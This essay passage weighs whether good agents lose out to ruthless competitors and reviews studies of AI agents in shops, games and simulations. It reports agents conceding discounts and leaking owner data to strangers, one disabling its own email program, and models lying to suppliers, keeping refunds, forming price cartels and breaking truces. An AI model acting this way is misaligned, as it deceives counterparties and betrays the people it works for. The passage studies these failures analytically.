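Carlsmith also describes more ordinary disadvantages. A good agent may refuse to lie or cheat, or may reject a winning strategy because it involves exploitation or tyranny. It may think carefully while a rival rushes ahead and makes mistakes that would horrify the rival on reflection. It also has to devote resources to keeping its values stable, which an agent that does not care what its successors want does not have to do. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith warns that this period covers only a small sample of the political systems that might exist.

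Carlsmith admits that he makes his argument easier by picking whichever rival would beat a good agent. A real rival might have scruples or people to protect. Nobody has shown that competition will produce locusts, but he suspects that it tends to, since agents that come to value power for itself may gain an edge over those that value it only as a means.

### Restraining competition

If locusts would win, the obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating them, or to stop them from growing. Carlsmith mentions limits on space colonisation, reproduction and military power. He compares such limits to Cronus eating his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Enforcing them would require a great deal of control, and whoever held it might be tyrannical or incompetent. A world without dangerous competition might also lack experimentation and discovery.

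The case for control also depends on how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. If every mind that intelligent is conscious, their world would at least contain a great deal of consciousness, though perhaps also a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith leaves this open, but concludes that the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the risks.

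*The past and future of good and evil* is more skeptical of such limits. It treats the wish to protect shared values from competition as a forager's attitude, which people can indulge today because they are rich, healthy and at peace. This may be good history, but people who inherited the worry from foragers could still be right that competition threatens those values.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks it exaggerates the danger. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value on average. Defence would be easier because whoever reaches a star system first can protect it with a small part of its resources, while an attacker has to send a much larger force a very long way. If so, good agents only have to reach some places first and don't have to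 match the locusts everywhere.

The same commenter mentions two complications. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, in which case defenders would have to build less efficient ones. It may also be possible to cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached, regardless of any defences. The commenter gives it a 40% chance of being feasible, but counts it separately because nobody would gain resources from it. If we treat the two estimates as independent, and assume that someone would cause vacuum decay if it were possible, the good agents' share has a 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, chance of surviving. The second assumption is very pessimistic, but the 20% figure does depend on leaving this risk out.

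These are one person's guesses, and another reader complained at first that they came without reasons. But they do show that the dispute depends on whether defence or attack is easy. If defence is easy, a good agent that falls somewhat behind keeps what it has, and the doctor can tolerate a richer rival, but if attack is easy, an agent that falls behind may lose everything.

If defence is easy, bad agents are protected too. Another commenter points out that if a distant colony started to torture its inhabitants, nobody could stop it by fighting a just war. Strong defences would satisfy someone who cares only about keeping a share of the universe, but someone who cares about everyone in it would want good government in place before colonisation began.

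### Competition as a source of cooperation

Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that competition produced much of human goodness, even though it may also threaten it. Humans evolved friendship, loyalty and a sense of fairness under fierce competition. Millidge thinks this happened because a group whose members help each other is much stronger than the same people fighting one another. On this account, even anger and envy are useful, because they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. If many AI systems compete, they might develop similar values for similar reasons.

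Competition does not always produce a single ruthless winner. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete intensely for much the same sunlight. When one species spreads, others do well by specialising in countering it, which limits its advantage. Millidge compares this to politics, where people band together against anyone who threatens to take over. An agent with 30% of all resources is weaker than seven others with 10% each acting together.

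Millidge says that cooperative values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, can gain something from one another, communicate well and remember who has cheated. The agents must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because working out each case would take too long and mistakes have serious consequences. An AI that could do the calculation might cooperate for centuries and then defect when it was safe to do so.

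The condition of equal power is the most troublesome. Humans evolved friendship and fairness, yet they keep billions of chickens in cages, and chickens cannot form a coalition or refuse to trade. Competition seems to reward kindness to those who can return it or punish its absence. Carlsmith makes a similar point about markets, which satisfy the preferences of those who can pay. If one machine wants staples and another wants paperclips, they can trade with each other even if no conscious being benefits. A morally perfect agent also cares about infants, animals and people too ill to work, and Millidge's argument gives no reason to think that this care would be an advantage.

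Unequal growth can also remove the reasons to cooperate. While the two clinics are about the same size, the doctor's rival has reason to treat her fairly, because he needs her referrals and she can take her patients elsewhere. After 45 years he has ten times her wealth and may no longer need her. If he then starts to cheat her, she will be exploited partly because he has outgrown her.

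## How AI agents trained to be helpful fare against exploiters

There is no morally perfect agent on which to test these arguments. But companies train language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, to help people and treat them well, and many people try to exploit these models. The models invent facts and make moral mistakes, so a model giving away its stock is not evidence of what a perfect agent would do. Such cases may still show whether training a system to be kind makes it easy to exploit, and whether greater capability solves the problem.

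None of the studies so far quite compares a model with an equally capable one that cares less about others, so none can show for certain that kindness caused a loss. Developers also train models largely to do what people ask, which makes these models more like a doctor who never refuses a request than one who wants her patients to get well. The main reply to the objection applies only to the second kind of doctor.

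### Project Vend

For *Project Vend* in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

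Employees talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes, got it to lower prices it had already quoted, and got some goods for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee had first asked for a cube as a joke. When others wanted them too, Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Those sales caused the steepest fall in the value of the business, which lost money over the month.

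An Anthropic employee asked Claudius why it offered staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If every employee had used the discount, the shop would have collected about 75% of its listed prices and lost money on anything it had marked up by less than about a third.

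Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to agree to requests. That could explain the discounts, but Claudius also made mistakes that helped nobody. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Some of the losses therefore came from incompetence, which may also explain part of the discounts.

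Claudius did turn down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Perhaps it gave in over prices because a discount doesn't harm the customer. But the money wasn't Claudius's own, and a shop assistant who gave the same discounts would be failing his employer, even if he was being kind to the customers.

The second phase of *Project Vend*, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices on other websites, keep records of its customers and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. The prices and waiting times it quoted increased but were more realistic. Weeks with a loss became rare, even though the business had opened branches in New York and London.

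Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour had much the same weakness as Claudius.

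Some employees moved on to other tricks. One convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new boss, and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the elected head of the business. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get things for free when Anthropic lent them the system.

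We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better models, because the tools and instructions also changed and the staff were getting tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic says requiring research was among the changes that helped most. A rule like this protects the shop without making the shopkeeper less kind, just as a doctor can be generous and still check her bank balance before she gives. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

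### Agents that obey strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, file storage and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, often by approaching them as strangers with no authority over them.

The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked obviously harmful, even when it did not help their owners. One disclosed the bank details of its owner, a character the researchers had invented. Another, under pressure from a researcher, handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The same agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret and, when she pressed it to delete the message, disabled its own email program. This did not protect the secret, because the message was still in the owner's online mailbox, and the owner had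 to set the program up again.

The agents often acted as if anyone had the right to give them orders, though they sometimes refused. One became suspicious and refused when a researcher asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how common they are. They also ignored the software's security advice, which is to keep people the owner does not trust from contacting the agent directly. Their results therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often they would happen in a more careful set-up. Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues more generally that training leaves language models with norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that can conflict, and that people can exploit these conflicts because the models cannot reason through them.

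### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Exploitation is easier to measure in a game, where losses are counted in points. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models, all now several years old, played ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. The table shows each model's total score, followed by its opponent's.

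| | Against a constant defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2** | 0, 100 | 80, 80 |
| **text-davinci-002** | 0, 100 | 80, 80 |
| **text-davinci-003** | 20, 80 | 98, 8 |
| **Claude 2** | 40, 60 | 98, 8 |
| **GPT-4** | 45, 55 | 80, 80 |

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round, whatever the other player did. Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 defended themselves better but cheated the unconditional cooperator in nine rounds out of ten. Only GPT-4 avoided both faults. It lost one round to the defector, as tit for tat would have, and never cheated the cooperator.

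But GPT-4 was far less forgiving than tit for tat. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, and GPT-4 defected against it nine times in a row. GPT-4 scored 90 and the program 10, a total of 100. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program at once, they would have scored 72 and 82, a total of 154. When the experimenters told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round. So kindness is probably not why it cooperated with the unconditional cooperator. GPT-4 did start cooperating again after the experimenters pointed out that the other player might make mistakes.

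In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested how models fare when successful strategies spread. Their main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, including tit for tat, and two copies each of a model from OpenAI and a model from Google. Everyone played everyone else for the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase could gain copies in the next. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. The models knew this chance and had instructions to maximise their own score.

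When the chance of ending was 10%, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in about 88% of its moves and grew from two copies to three, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at two. When the chance was 75%, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves and Gemini in 2.2%. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The final population was 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round.

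A 10% chance of the game ending gives the next round a weight of 0.9. A 75% chance gives it a weight of 0.25, well below the two thirds that a selfish player needs for cooperating with tit for tat to be in its interest. Gemini changed its play roughly as this theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini did not. GPT-4o mini, the cooperative model, averaged 2.17 points a move, only slightly less than Gemini's 2.21, but it fell behind the rest of the population while Gemini stayed ahead.

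An agent that cares about everyone's points might have cooperated in those short matches anyway. By its own standard, dying out would matter because the players that replaced it nearly always defect against each other, earning about 1 point a round when they could have had 3.

Another tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After an opponent cheated it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. All three began with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude, the most forgiving, with five, and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave more than one defection in three, the most that is safe against a patient, selfish opponent, so either could have lost much more to an opponent who noticed.

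Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small, cheap models, so chance may have affected which strategies survived. Their results also don't show why GPT-4o mini was so cooperative. It may have learned to be kind, or it may have reasoned badly about short matches. When explaining one move, it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end and then wrote that it would cooperate to build trust.

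Better reasoning may protect a model by making it less kind. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms, and groups that contained more of them earned less over repeated rounds. According to the main reply to the objection, an agent can be hard to exploit and still kind, but these models do not seem to be examples. Thinking about the other player can also increase cooperation, however. When Akata and colleagues matched GPT-4 with 195 people, asking the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own made mutual cooperation slightly more common.

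### Models that cheat their suppliers

Within a year of Claudius's losses, Andon Labs found that newer Claude models took advantage of others. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year and has to cope with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

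TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. According to Claude World, an unofficial website, the model also got a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them.

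In Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models compete, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices. The business magazine Inc. reports that it also steered them towards expensive suppliers and kept the cheap ones secret. Futurism reports that it sold rivals chocolate bars at a considerable markup when they badly needed stock.

Two of the agents that obeyed strangers in Shapira and colleagues' study also ran on Opus 4.6. So the same model can obey a stranger when it works as a personal assistant and cheat a supplier when its job is to make money. This makes it hard to say how kind the model is, let alone whether its kindness makes it exploitable. Its instructions and setting seem to affect its behavior at least as much as its training does.

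Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than its predecessors had, and that the testers found none of the earlier deception. The model also performed worse. Its honesty might explain this, but it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate Andon Labs test, so it may have been weaker for other reasons.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, was deceptive again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model invented a lower offer from another distributor to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But the news aggregator Distill Intelligence reports that it underperformed on Vending-Bench, so cheating did not guarantee a high score.

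Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated vending competition against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented quotes from competitors and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds. At one point it recognised that fixing prices might be illegal, but it later moved towards similar agreements.

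All of this happened in a simulation, so no real customers lost money. The simulation may also overstate how profitable cheating would be in a real shop, because the score counts only money and a business that closes after a year has little reason to fear how a cheated supplier will respond later. The results suggest that a capable model trained to be helpful need not be easy to exploit, but they don't show that it will stay honest when it has an incentive to make money.

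### Honest and hard to exploit

GPT-5.5 is probably the nearest case to a system with both qualities. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who cited Andon Labs' results. He said GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 using clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but if he was right, an honest agent can do better than a dishonest one under the same rules.

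This still doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is hard to exploit, because a final balance depends on much more than losses to cheats, such as whether the model ordered the right drinks. Honesty is also hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. That broke an agreement to overcharge customers, which a good agent would not have made.

A convincing test would separately measure what the agent loses to cheats, how often it deceives people and how it treats those who are honest. Suppose 100 customers each ask for a $3 refund and ten are lying. A shop that pays everyone loses $30 to liars, while a shop that pays nobody loses nothing to them but keeps $270 that it owes to the other 90 customers. If we looked only at the balance, the second shop would seem better run. A good agent would pay nearly all of the 90, even if that meant paying some of the liars too.

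The exploiters in such a test would have to try hard and make many attempts. Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts to cheat an agent and all fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it is 3%, someone who makes another 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers could find out whether kindness causes the losses by comparing two versions of the same model, only one of them trained to care about others, with the same tools and instructions. They could then repeat the comparison with a stronger model to see whether capability closes any gap. Some of the customers should be people who really need help and cannot pay, because otherwise a model could pass the test by refusing everyone.
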